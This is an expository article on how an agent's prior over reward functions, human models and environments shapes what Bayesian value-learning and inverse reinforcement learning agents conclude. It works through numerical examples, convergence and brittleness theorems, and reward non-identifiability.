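# How much the prior shapes what a value-learning agent concludes

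## What is a prior over values, and how does an agent update it?

In value learning, an artificial agent starts out uncertain about what a person values and learns about it from evidence, most often the person's behaviour, instead of having a designer write down its goal. LessWrong's *value learning* page traces the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, which proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe such an agent as trying to optimise the state of the world according to a true utility function it does not know.

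Such an agent needs a starting probability distribution, called the prior, which somebody has to choose before the agent has seen any data. In much of statistics this choice is only a modest concern. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the prior as softening the effect of a finite dataset, so that a few data points do not pull an estimate far from the truth. In that role, a questionable prior is a temporary problem because more data will correct it. When an agent is learning a person's values, however, more data corrects some of its conclusions but can leave others exactly as the prior set them.

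### Environments, policies and rewards

Most work on the subject describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process, whose standard parts Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. There is a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the person has taken some action in the current one. Together these make up the environment. A reward function gives a number for taking a particular action in a particular state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists use the same word for taxes and regulations, which is not the sense here.)

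In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function, for example 1 for winning a game of chess and -1 for losing it, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters for Google Maps routes. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

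Large value-learning systems generally return a single reward function. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to settle for one. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with very many demonstrations, and any real set of demonstrations is limited. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore keeps a probability for every reward function under consideration. The prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, before it sees any demonstrations.

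### Updating on a choice of lunch

Suppose a person picks an apple over a packet of crisps at lunch, and an agent considers three hypotheses about why: the person values health (H), likes sweet tastes (T), or prefers crisps and picked the apple by mistake or on a whim (C). The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis is true. Let it be 0.9 for H, 0.9 for T and 0.1 for C.

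To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. An agent whose prior was 0.45 for H, 0.45 for T and 0.10 for C gets products of 0.405, 0.405 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82. Dividing each product by 0.82 gives a posterior of about 0.494, 0.494 and 0.012. The agent uses this posterior as its prior at the next lunch.

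The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, the ratio of one probability to another. The new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The ratio of C's likelihood to H's is 0.1 to 0.9, so each apple divides the odds of C against H by 9. The ratio of H's likelihood to T's is 1, so an apple doesn't change the odds between H and T.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

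In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of update into a general method. They assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, and is not, say, trying out actions in order to explore. They also assume that the person's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption makes the observed choices independent of one another once the reward function is fixed, so the likelihoods of separate choices multiply. Write R for a reward function, D for the observed pairs of states and actions (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, and P(R) for the prior. The posterior is then

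P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × exp( α × [ Q\*(s₁, a₁, R) + Q\*(s₂, a₂, R) + … ] )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling. Q\*(s, a, R) is the total discounted reward, measured by R, that the person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. An action with a high Q\* is a good choice under R, so observing it raises the probability of R.

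In Ramachandran and Amir's account, the constant α represents confidence in the person's ability to choose high-value actions. At α = 0, the model treats every choice as random. As α grows, the modeled person comes close to never making a mistake. People who choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of α times value are Boltzmann-rational. Rawat and Rust point out that economists call the same formula multinomial logit.

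With only two options, the probability of the apple depends on α times the difference in value between apple and crisps. It equals 0.9 when that product is ln 9, or about 2.2. So the likelihoods in the lunch example correspond to α = 1 and an apple worth 2.2 more than crisps under H and T, and 2.2 less under C. Doubling α while keeping the values fixed raises the probability of an apple under H and T to 81/82, and each apple then divides the odds on C by 81. Setting α to zero makes the apple equally likely under all three hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing from it. How quickly evidence outweighs the prior therefore depends heavily on α, which describes the person's competence and not their values.

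There is a wrinkle in the formula. A proper probability for one choice needs a denominator that sums the exponentials over all the available actions, and this sum depends on R. Ramachandran and Amir fold it into a single normalising constant. If one takes that literally, a reward function that assigns high value to every action gains probability for that reason alone. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the 2007 likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They chose to specify how policies depend on rewards explicitly. Current work, including that of Bajgar and colleagues, writes the denominator out:

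P(D | R) = ∏ [exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q\*(s, a′, R))], where the product is over observations and the sum is over every action a′ available to the person in state s.

The basic recipe of prior times Boltzmann likelihood is still the one in use, nearly twenty years on.

### From beliefs to actions

An agent needs a decision rule to act on its posterior, and the usual one is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward, weighting each reward function by its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the agent can instead average the reward functions using those weights, then find the best policy for the average. The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, total discounted reward is a weighted sum of the rewards at each state. The weights depend on how often and how soon the policy visits each state, not on the reward function. The average of these sums therefore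 equals the sum computed from the average rewards, so the best policy for the average reward function also has the highest expected reward.

The rule depends only on the mean of the posterior and ignores its spread, so two agents with very different posteriors will act alike if the means are the same. Designers can use other rules, and Bajgar and colleagues also consider a risk-averse criterion, which scores a policy by how it does in its worst cases.

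*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which does not. Once the robot has stopped learning and works alone, its best policy again maximises the mean reward. In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. In the case the paper works through, she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. A robot that starts with a uniform prior and sees two staples has a uniform posterior between 0 and 1/3, and acts as though θ were 1/6.

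In this example, how much the prior affects the robot's action depends on what the robot has seen. Fifty of each is always worth 50, while 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ), which is more than 50 whenever θ is below 4/9. After seeing two staples, the robot knows that θ is below 1/3, so it will make 90 staples under any prior that allowed for such values. After seeing one of each, it knows only that θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and its choice depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives a mean of 1/2, and the robot makes 50 of each. A prior that leans towards staples might give a mean of 0.4, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 54 by its own estimate.

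### Three choices that go by the same name

The word "prior" covers at least three separate choices in this literature, and a claim about one of them may be false of another.

The most obvious prior is the one over reward functions, P(R) in the formula above. Ramachandran and Amir offer several, including a uniform prior, which treats all rewards within some range as equally likely, and a Laplace prior, which suits problems where most states have almost no reward.

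A prior over human models assigns probabilities to the ways people's values might lead to their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call each such link a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, including any biases. They note that the likelihood of someone's behaviour given a reward function is undefined until one assigns probabilities to planners. The Boltzmann formula makes this choice implicitly by giving all the probability to one type of planner. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis relax this assumption slightly by treating the constant α as unknown and giving it a prior.

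*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that places a prior over a person's utilities, beliefs, noisiness and tendency to give in to temptation, and infers all of these together. In one test, a simulated diner goes to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe, because a person heading there may give in to temptation at a donut shop on the way. Lowering the prior probability that the diner chooses very noisily raised this figure. A version of the model that leaves out temptation concludes that the diner prefers donuts, even with the same prior over utilities.

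Researchers now use similar methods to study machines. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers what language models appear to value in games about shared resources, together with parameters for short-sighted planning, habit and lapses. It includes these parameters because, as with people, a systematic error left out of the model of choice distorts the estimated preferences.

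A prior over environments concerns how the world works, not what anyone wants. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the example of an online shop that does not know how customers will respond to its suggestions. Its prior might be that a customer who has just put one brand in the basket will probably want more of it. In the most ambitious versions, the hypotheses are computer programs that could generate everything the agent observes, and a Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs more weight.

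Everitt and Hutter show how beliefs about the world and about values combine. Their agent may take only actions that do not tamper with its own evidence about what is valuable. It scores an action a as

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u.

Here B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and C(u) is its prior probability for the utility function u. If B is accurate but C is poor, the agent will predict the results of its actions correctly and still choose badly.

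### Three ways to measure dependence on a prior

One can test how much a prior matters by giving two agents different priors and the same data, then comparing them, though the result depends on what one compares.

One option is to compare the probabilities that the two agents give to the person's next choice. Another is to compare their beliefs about values, using either their posteriors over reward functions or the distance between the average reward functions those posteriors imply. A third is to compare their actions, for which the natural measure is regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Two agents may disagree about a lot without losing any value, as when the robot in the office makes staples under every prior, and they may also agree on every prediction but act differently.

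An experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives indirect evidence that these measures can disagree. A simulated robot watched demonstrations on a grid and inferred what the demonstrator valued, for 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters. The researchers scored the robot on its regret, on the difference between the true and inferred rewards, and on the difference between the paths expected under each. They found relatively little correlation among the three scores, which suggests that good performance on one is a weak guide to the others. Cronbach's alpha, an index that reaches 1 when several measures agree completely, was 0.47. The evidence is indirect because the scores measure distance from the truth rather than distance between two priors.

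Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what this person values.

### The apple and the medicine

Adding a second agent to the lunch example illustrates all three measures. Agent A has the prior used above, with 0.45 for H, 0.45 for T and 0.10 for C. Agent B has a prior of 0.09 for H, 0.01 for T and 0.90 for C, so it is nearly sure that the person prefers crisps and favours health among the alternatives. Both agents use the same likelihoods, and the person picks the apple every day.

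| Apples seen | A's belief in H / T / C | A's probability of an apple next | B's belief in H / T / C | B's probability of an apple next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 / 0.450 / 0.100 | 0.820 | 0.090 / 0.010 / 0.900 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.494 / 0.494 / 0.012 | 0.890 | 0.450 / 0.050 / 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.499 / 0.499 / 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.810 / 0.090 / 0.100 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.500 / 0.500 / 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.889 / 0.099 / 0.012 | 0.890 |
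| 4 | 0.500 / 0.500 / 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.899 / 0.100 / 0.001 | 0.899 |

At the start, A predicts an apple with probability 0.82 and B with probability 0.18. A's initial odds on C, against H and T together, are 1 to 9, and B's are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. Each apple divides the odds by 9, so B needs exactly two more apples than A to reach the same odds on C. In the table, B's predictions therefore repeat A's two rows later. After four apples the two predictions differ by about 0.001, so anyone who compared only the agents' lunch predictions would conclude that the prior no longer mattered.

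Their beliefs about values have not converged. H and T give the apple the same probability, so more lunches would not change the odds of H to T, which stay at 1 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B. As C becomes less probable, the probability of H approaches 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B.

Now the person falls ill, and each agent must decide whether to give a medicine that works but tastes bitter. Compared with doing nothing, giving it is worth +1 if the person values health and −3 if the person cares about sweet taste. Both agents can largely ignore C because its probability is negligible. Agent A calculates 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 and withholds the medicine. Agent B calculates 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6 and gives it.

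The decision depends on whether the odds of H to T are above or below 3 to 1, where the expected value is zero. Those odds came entirely from the prior. B's odds are the ratio of 0.09 to 0.01, two small numbers that a designer might have filled in without much thought, since B began by putting 90 percent of its belief elsewhere. A's refusal forgoes a benefit of 1 if the person values health, and B's dose does harm worth 3 if the person cares about sweet taste.

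## When do observations outweigh the prior?

The two agents at lunch soon agreed about the next apple but never about health and sweet taste, because only some of their hypotheses gave different probabilities to what they saw. When hypotheses differ in this way, we can estimate how many observations it takes to overcome a given prior.

### The cost of a bad prior

Take two hypotheses, A and B, and observations x₁ to xₙ that are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each observation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

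log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ | B)]

The prior enters once, as the starting point, and every observation then adds or subtracts something. If A is true, the average amount that one observation adds is

D(A‖B) = Σ P(x | A) × log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)], summed over the possible observations x.

This quantity, D, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of B from A. It is zero if A and B give every observation the same probability, and positive otherwise. After n observations, the evidence for A is roughly n × D. So if the prior odds are K to 1 against A, the two hypotheses become equally probable after about (log K) / D observations. If two agents' prior odds differ by a factor of K, the agent that starts further from the truth needs about (log K) / D more observations to reach the same odds.

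*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) gives an example that shows how few extra observations can be needed to overcome a wrong prior. A bag holds 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips ten heads in a row. The odds that it is the unfair coin start at 1 to 101 and double with each head, reaching 1,024 to 101, or a probability of 0.91. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the bag holds a million coins, one of them unfair. Its odds start about 9,900 times lower, which is a little over 13 doublings, so it needs 13 or 14 more heads to be about as confident.

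Small errors in the likelihood also have little effect here. If the "fair" coins actually land tails 51 percent of the time, but the agent assumes they are exactly fair and came from a bag of 100, it calculates 0.912 instead of the correct 0.925.

The information in each observation usually matters more than the size of the error in the prior. An agent trying to tell a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time from a fair one gains only about 0.0002 units of information per flip (in natural logarithms), so it needs about 46,000 flips to overcome the same 9,900-fold error. If the observations carry no information (D = 0), as was the case for health and sweetness, no number of them is enough.

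The formula gives an average, and individual runs of data vary around it. In the lunch example, it took two lunches, with an apple chosen each time, to offset the factor of 81 between the agents. It would have taken two and a half lunches on average if the person had chosen apples only nine times in ten.

### Estimating a number

Often an agent wants to estimate a quantity and not choose between two hypotheses. Suppose it is estimating how much a person values an hour of free time. Its prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance τ², and each observation equals the true value plus a normal error with variance σ². After n observations with average x̄, the posterior mean is

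w × m + (1 − w) × x̄, where w = (σ²/τ²) / (σ²/τ² + n).

The prior therefore has the same weight as σ²/τ² observations, so halving its standard deviation, τ, quadruples its weight. If the errors have a standard deviation, σ, of £6, a prior with a standard deviation of £2 counts for 36/4 = 9 observations, and one with a standard deviation of £1 counts for 36.

The table compares two agents whose prior means are £10 and £30. They have the same spread and see the same data.

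| Observations | Prior's weight (spread £2) | Gap between estimates | Prior's weight (spread £1) | Gap between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | £20.00 | 1.000 | £20.00 |
| 9 | 0.500 | £10.00 | 0.800 | £16.00 |
| 36 | 0.200 | £4.00 | 0.500 | £10.00 |
| 100 | 0.083 | £1.65 | 0.265 | £5.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | £0.18 | 0.035 | £0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | £0.02 | 0.004 | £0.07 |

With the wider prior, each agent's posterior standard deviation after 100 observations is about £0.57, so the agents still disagree by nearly three standard deviations. After 10,000 observations the standard deviation is £0.06, and the gap between the agents is less than a third of that. The gap shrinks as 1/n, while the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n, so the disagreement eventually becomes negligible relative to their remaining uncertainty.

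### Three convergence theorems

Statisticians have proved that something similar happens far beyond bell curves, under conditions that differ from theorem to theorem.

Joseph Doob proved the oldest of the general results in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full statement and proof. Apart from a technical condition, the theorem requires only that the observations be independent draws from one distribution and that different parameter values give different distributions, so that the parameter is identified. If the true parameter is itself drawn from the prior, then with probability 1 any neighbourhood of it, however small, ends up with nearly all the posterior probability.

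The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's current estimate equals the average of the estimates it expects to hold later, since otherwise it should already have changed its mind. Sequences of estimates with this property converge. Here they converge to the truth because an infinite run of data reveals the exact frequency of every kind of observation, and those frequencies identify the parameter.

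The theorem's weakness is that it assumes the true parameter value is a draw from the prior, so the posterior can fail on any set of values to which the prior gives probability zero. An agent that puts all its prior probability on one value satisfies the theorem but never learns anything. Miller replies that the prior is at fault here. When the unknown is a finite list of numbers, a designer can choose a density that is positive everywhere, and the exceptions then have zero total volume. Still, he concedes that the theorem does not settle whether the posterior converges at any particular value, a drawback that *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also emphasises.

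*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that if two agents' posteriors both converge to the truth, they must also converge to each other. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agreement in predictions, which requires neither independent observations nor identified parameters. Let P be the true process and Q an agent's probabilities. If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then the largest difference between their predictions, over all future events, shrinks to zero with probability 1. Two agents' predictions will likewise converge if neither agent rules out anything the other considers possible.

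Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), applies this to learning agents. Suppose an agent's prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses and the true one has weight w. The mixture then gives every event at least w times its true probability, so it never assigns zero probability to something that might happen, and its predictions merge with the truth. The predictions of the two agents at lunch merge in this sense, but the agents still disagree about what the person values.

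*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. The condition is also stricter than it looks, because "all events in the future" includes events about the infinite long run. Suppose a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, and an agent's prior spreads its probability evenly over all possible biases. The event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.6" has a true probability of one, but the agent gives it probability zero and always will. Full merging therefore fails, even though the agent's prediction for the next flip approaches 0.6. For most purposes, only predictions about the next flip, or the next thousand, matter.

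The Bernstein-von Mises theorem reaches a stronger conclusion under stronger assumptions. The unknown must be a finite list of numbers, the model must contain the true distribution and vary smoothly with those numbers, and the prior must have a positive, continuous density around the truth. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution whose centre and spread depend only on the data and the likelihood, so the prior drops out, as it did in the table. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the agent's intervals therefore become reliable in the ordinary statistical sense. If it computes a 95 percent interval from each of many datasets, about 95 percent of the intervals will contain the true value.

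### Hypotheses the prior leaves out

All these results fail if the prior rules out the truth. The log-odds formula then starts at minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can make up for that. Statisticians call the remedy Cromwell's rule, which Owhadi and colleagues describe as giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of every parameter value. Under a bell curve, each single value has probability zero, but this does no harm because every neighbourhood around it has positive probability.

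Even a prior that rules out no possibility can fail when the unknown is a curve of any shape, a reward function over a continuous range of states, or anything else that a finite list of numbers can't describe. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that the posterior in such cases can miss the truth for a very large set of possible truths, even when the prior seems well chosen.

In an example Diaconis and Freedman gave in 1986, each observation equals an unknown centre plus an error drawn from an unknown symmetric distribution. They used a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for unknown distributions, and built it around the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. For some true error distributions, the posterior for the centre never settles on the right value, however many observations arrive. The agent ends up estimating the centre as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve, even though the prior seems to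 leave their shape open.

Kleijn's *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) treats Freedman's results as a sign that Doob's theorem lacks a condition. Lorraine Schwartz supplied one in 1965. She showed that the posterior converges if the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within any given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the truth, however small, and the data can separate the truth from hypotheses further away. The first requirement fits the log-odds calculation, since the divergence measures how fast the log-odds shift from a false hypothesis toward the truth. The condition is not necessary, and Kleijn gives examples where no prior meets it but the posterior still converges.

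### When every hypothesis is wrong

So far we have assumed that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Jewson calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution that generated the data, and he considers this normal in practice.

If the true distribution is T, each observation moves the log odds of A against B by D(T‖B) − D(T‖A) on average. The odds therefore drift towards whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence from T, even if both are false. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.7 towards heads. The divergences are about 0.020 and 0.087, so each flip adds an average of about 0.067 to the log odds of 0.4 against 0.7. After 1,000 flips the odds are typically around 10²⁹ to 1, and the agent is almost certain that the fair coin has a bias of 0.4.

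Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the Bernstein-von Mises theorem to misspecified models in 2012. Under regularity conditions, the posterior still approaches a narrow normal distribution, but it is centred on the parameter value with the smallest divergence from the truth. Its width is generally wrong, so a 95 percent interval doesn't cover even that value 95 percent of the time. Jewson points out that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't correct errors in the model. An agent with a wrong model of how people choose can therefore grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

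How much harm this does depends on what the agent is estimating. Owhadi and colleagues consider an agent that assumes a normal distribution when the truth has some other shape. It will learn the correct mean and standard deviation but may be badly wrong about how often an observation falls at least six standard deviations from the mean. The probability is about 2 in a billion under the normal distribution, but 1 in 36 under some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, which is about 14 million times as likely. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is extreme and that a modest sample from such a distribution would look nothing like a bell curve. A distribution that is normal in the middle with somewhat heavier tails would be much harder to detect.

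One common repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, which makes the agent learn more slowly and keeps its posterior wider. This multiplies every observation's contribution in the log-odds formula by w. With w = 0.5, overcoming a given prior takes twice as many observations, so the agent is better protected against a wrong likelihood but depends more on its prior. In the long run, the posterior still centres on the same wrong value. Jewson reviews other methods that replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit, such as one that gives less weight to outliers. If the model is wrong, these methods settle on different parameter values from the standard method, and somebody has to decide which kind of error matters least.

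### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues proved that an almost correct model can give completely wrong conclusions. They measure how close the model is to correct by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

In their simplest example, an agent estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 from a single measurement, 0.5, recorded to finite precision. Model *a* is a family of distributions with a parameter θ between 0 and 1. Most of the probability lies near 1 when θ is near 1, and near 0 when θ is near 0. With a uniform prior on θ, the estimated mean is about 0.5 before the measurement and 0.5 after it.

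Model *b* is the same as model *a*, except that for every θ below 0.999, the density in a narrow gap around 0.5 is a billionth of what it is in model *a*. The total variation distance between the models is at most a constant times the width of the gap, so narrowing the gap can make the distance as small as one likes. But if the measurement falls inside the gap, that result is almost impossible under any θ below 0.999. The values above 0.999 are then favoured by roughly a thousand to one, although their prior probability was only 0.001, and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1. A mirror-image model moves it to nearly 0.

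The general theorem covers any quantity of interest and any number of observations. It requires that no distribution in the model puts much probability on a very small region, which is true of most models of continuous data. The theorem applies to the set of all priors and models within a chosen distance of the original, however small that distance is. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior values across this set cover the whole range that the original prior allowed. The precision needed does not depend on the number of observations. Following Cromwell's rule makes this problem worse, because a prior that rules nothing out allows the widest range.

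A second theorem doesn't involve a nearby model. It applies when an agent's designer specifies only finitely many features of the prior, such as how the first k moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, the mean of its square and so on) are distributed. With precise enough data, the posterior mean can again be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how one fills in the rest of the prior.

The precision involved can be extreme, though. Owhadi and colleagues give a formula for a single measurement. With one moment specified, it guarantees that some prior in the class yields a posterior mean of at least 0.9 if the measurement is accurate to about one part in a million. With five, the formula gives that guarantee only at an accuracy of about 10⁻²³. They note that, for a fixed precision, this kind of brittleness disappears once enough moments are specified. They also exempt cases with finitely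 many possible outcomes, which would include a person choosing from a short menu.

### A prior built to fit the data

Nobody would choose model *b* in advance, because its gap lies exactly where the measurement fell, and one has to see the data to know where that is. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior depends on the data in every Bayesian sensitivity analysis, which reports the highest and lowest posterior values across a class of reasonable priors. Anyone who rejects brittleness for this reason must also reject sensitivity analysis. In a longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), they consider a weaker complaint, that these priors depend on the data *too much*. They argue that this is circular, because the degree of dependence determines the degree of brittleness.

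One could also object that model *b* makes the actual measurement far too improbable. To test this, Owhadi and colleagues added a rule that every distribution in the model must give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. They then estimated the probability that the unknown distribution gives to numbers of at least 3/4, where the only other information is that its mean is expected to be 3/8. Before any data, the highest possible estimate is 1/2. With very precise data, it becomes α²/(α² + 1), which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10.

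The log-odds formula explains these numbers. The worst prior starts with even odds between a distribution concentrated at 3/4 and one concentrated at 0, and the rule allows a likelihood ratio of up to α² between them. If the tolerance applies to each observation separately, the ratios multiply, so a tolerance of 10 percent (a factor of 1.1) over 25 observations allows odds of 117 to 1. At α = 1 the estimate cannot move, but the agent also cannot learn anything. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, since an agent learns from the same likelihood ratios that allow a badly chosen prior to distort its estimate.

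Their reply is convincing about what a sensitivity analysis can certify, but less convincing as a forecast for an agent whose designer fixed the prior beforehand, since a narrow gap would coincide with the data only by luck. Owhadi and colleagues accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness. They suggest instead measuring the probability, over possible datasets, that two priors lead to substantially different answers. By this standard, a prior that follows Cromwell's rule is robust if the model is well specified and its parameters lie in a bounded, closed range. If the model is misspecified, even a smooth and sensible prior may not be robust.

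### Stability under other distances

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, reached a more reassuring result by measuring closeness differently. Owhadi and colleagues count two models as close if they agree about most of the data that might have appeared. Sprungk compares the log-likelihoods that the models give to the data that did appear, averaged over the prior. With this measure, a small enough change in the log-likelihood can cause only a small change in the posterior. Models *a* and *b* are far apart by this measure, because for almost every θ the likelihoods they give to the observed measurement differ by a factor of a billion.

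For changes to the prior, with the likelihood held fixed, he proved that

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors,

where both distances are total variation. Z is the average likelihood of the data under the original prior, on a scale where the best possible fit has likelihood 1.

In the bag-of-coins example, Z is about 0.011 after ten heads, so the bound allows a change in the prior to grow by a factor of up to 186. If an agent moves all of the unfair coin's prior probability, which is less than 0.01, to the fair coins, its posterior probability for the unfair coin drops from 0.91 to 0. That drop is 93 times as large as the change in the unfair coin's prior probability, or half of what the bound permits.

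As an agent collects more data, or more accurate data, Z usually falls and the bound becomes weaker. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) adds lower bounds, which show that the sensitivity in general does grow, not just that it could. This seems to contradict the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, in which data make the prior irrelevant. Sprungk's explanation is that the theorem assumes a prior that allows for the truth, whereas his bound must cover every prior within a certain distance, including some that give probability zero to a small region around the truth. Removing that region barely changes the prior, but the posterior then has to concentrate elsewhere, and more data concentrate it there further.

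Sprungk proved a similar bound using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite when one prior rules out something the other allows. This excludes the troublesome deletions. Owhadi and colleagues doubt this solves the problem, partly because most pairs of distributions over whole functions are infinitely far apart by that measure, including many that look alike.

By the same reasoning, a small addition to a prior is valuable. Owhadi and colleagues consider a prior that leaves out the truth and mix in a fraction ε of another prior concentrated around it. The new prior is within ε of the old one in total variation distance, but only the new one leads to the truth. By the log-odds calculation, an ε of one in a million delays the agent by only about 14/D observations, where D is the divergence of its best wrong hypothesis from the truth.

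An agent that updates many times can also delete hypotheses by accident. Owhadi and colleagues raise this concern about models that use each posterior, often an approximate one, as the next prior. If a program stores its posterior as 1,000 sampled hypotheses, it will almost certainly omit a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, and no later evidence can restore it.

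## What can behaviour never settle about a person's rewards?

Inverse reinforcement learning always produces ties like the one between health and sweet taste at lunch. Even if an agent knows the environment, has a correct model of how the person chooses, and can watch the person indefinitely, many reward functions will explain the behaviour equally well. The set of all these functions is called the feasible set.

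Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of reward functions consistent with a person's behaviour, assuming the person always acts optimally. A reward function belongs to this set if the person could never gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then returning to their usual policy. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs, because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) excludes it by requiring that rewards be non-negative and sum to 1. But a reward function that gives every action the same small positive number meets that requirement and is just as uninformative.

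### Constants and scale

If the person's decisions go on forever, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The ranking of policies stays the same, so behaviour cannot reveal c.

Adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour if the person can end the process. Suppose that finishing a chore gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, while waiting gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person finishes at once. Now add 1 to the reward for every step, up to and including the last. Finishing at once is then worth 6, but waiting forever is worth 10, so the person never finishes.

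Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. But it changes how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, because it has the same effect as multiplying α by that number. If the agent knows α, it can therefore infer how strongly the person cares from how often they choose the worse option. Otherwise, it learns only the product of α and the rewards, and other kinds of unknown mistakes add more ambiguity.

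### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a much larger family of changes, called potential shaping. It applies to rewards that may depend on the next state, s′, as well as on the current state and action. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each step the person receives an extra γΦ(s′) for arriving in s′. On the next step they lose Φ(s′) for starting there, which is worth γΦ(s′) after one step of discounting. Over an endless path these extra terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

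Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) require Φ to be zero in any state that ends the process, which rules out the constant used in the chore example.

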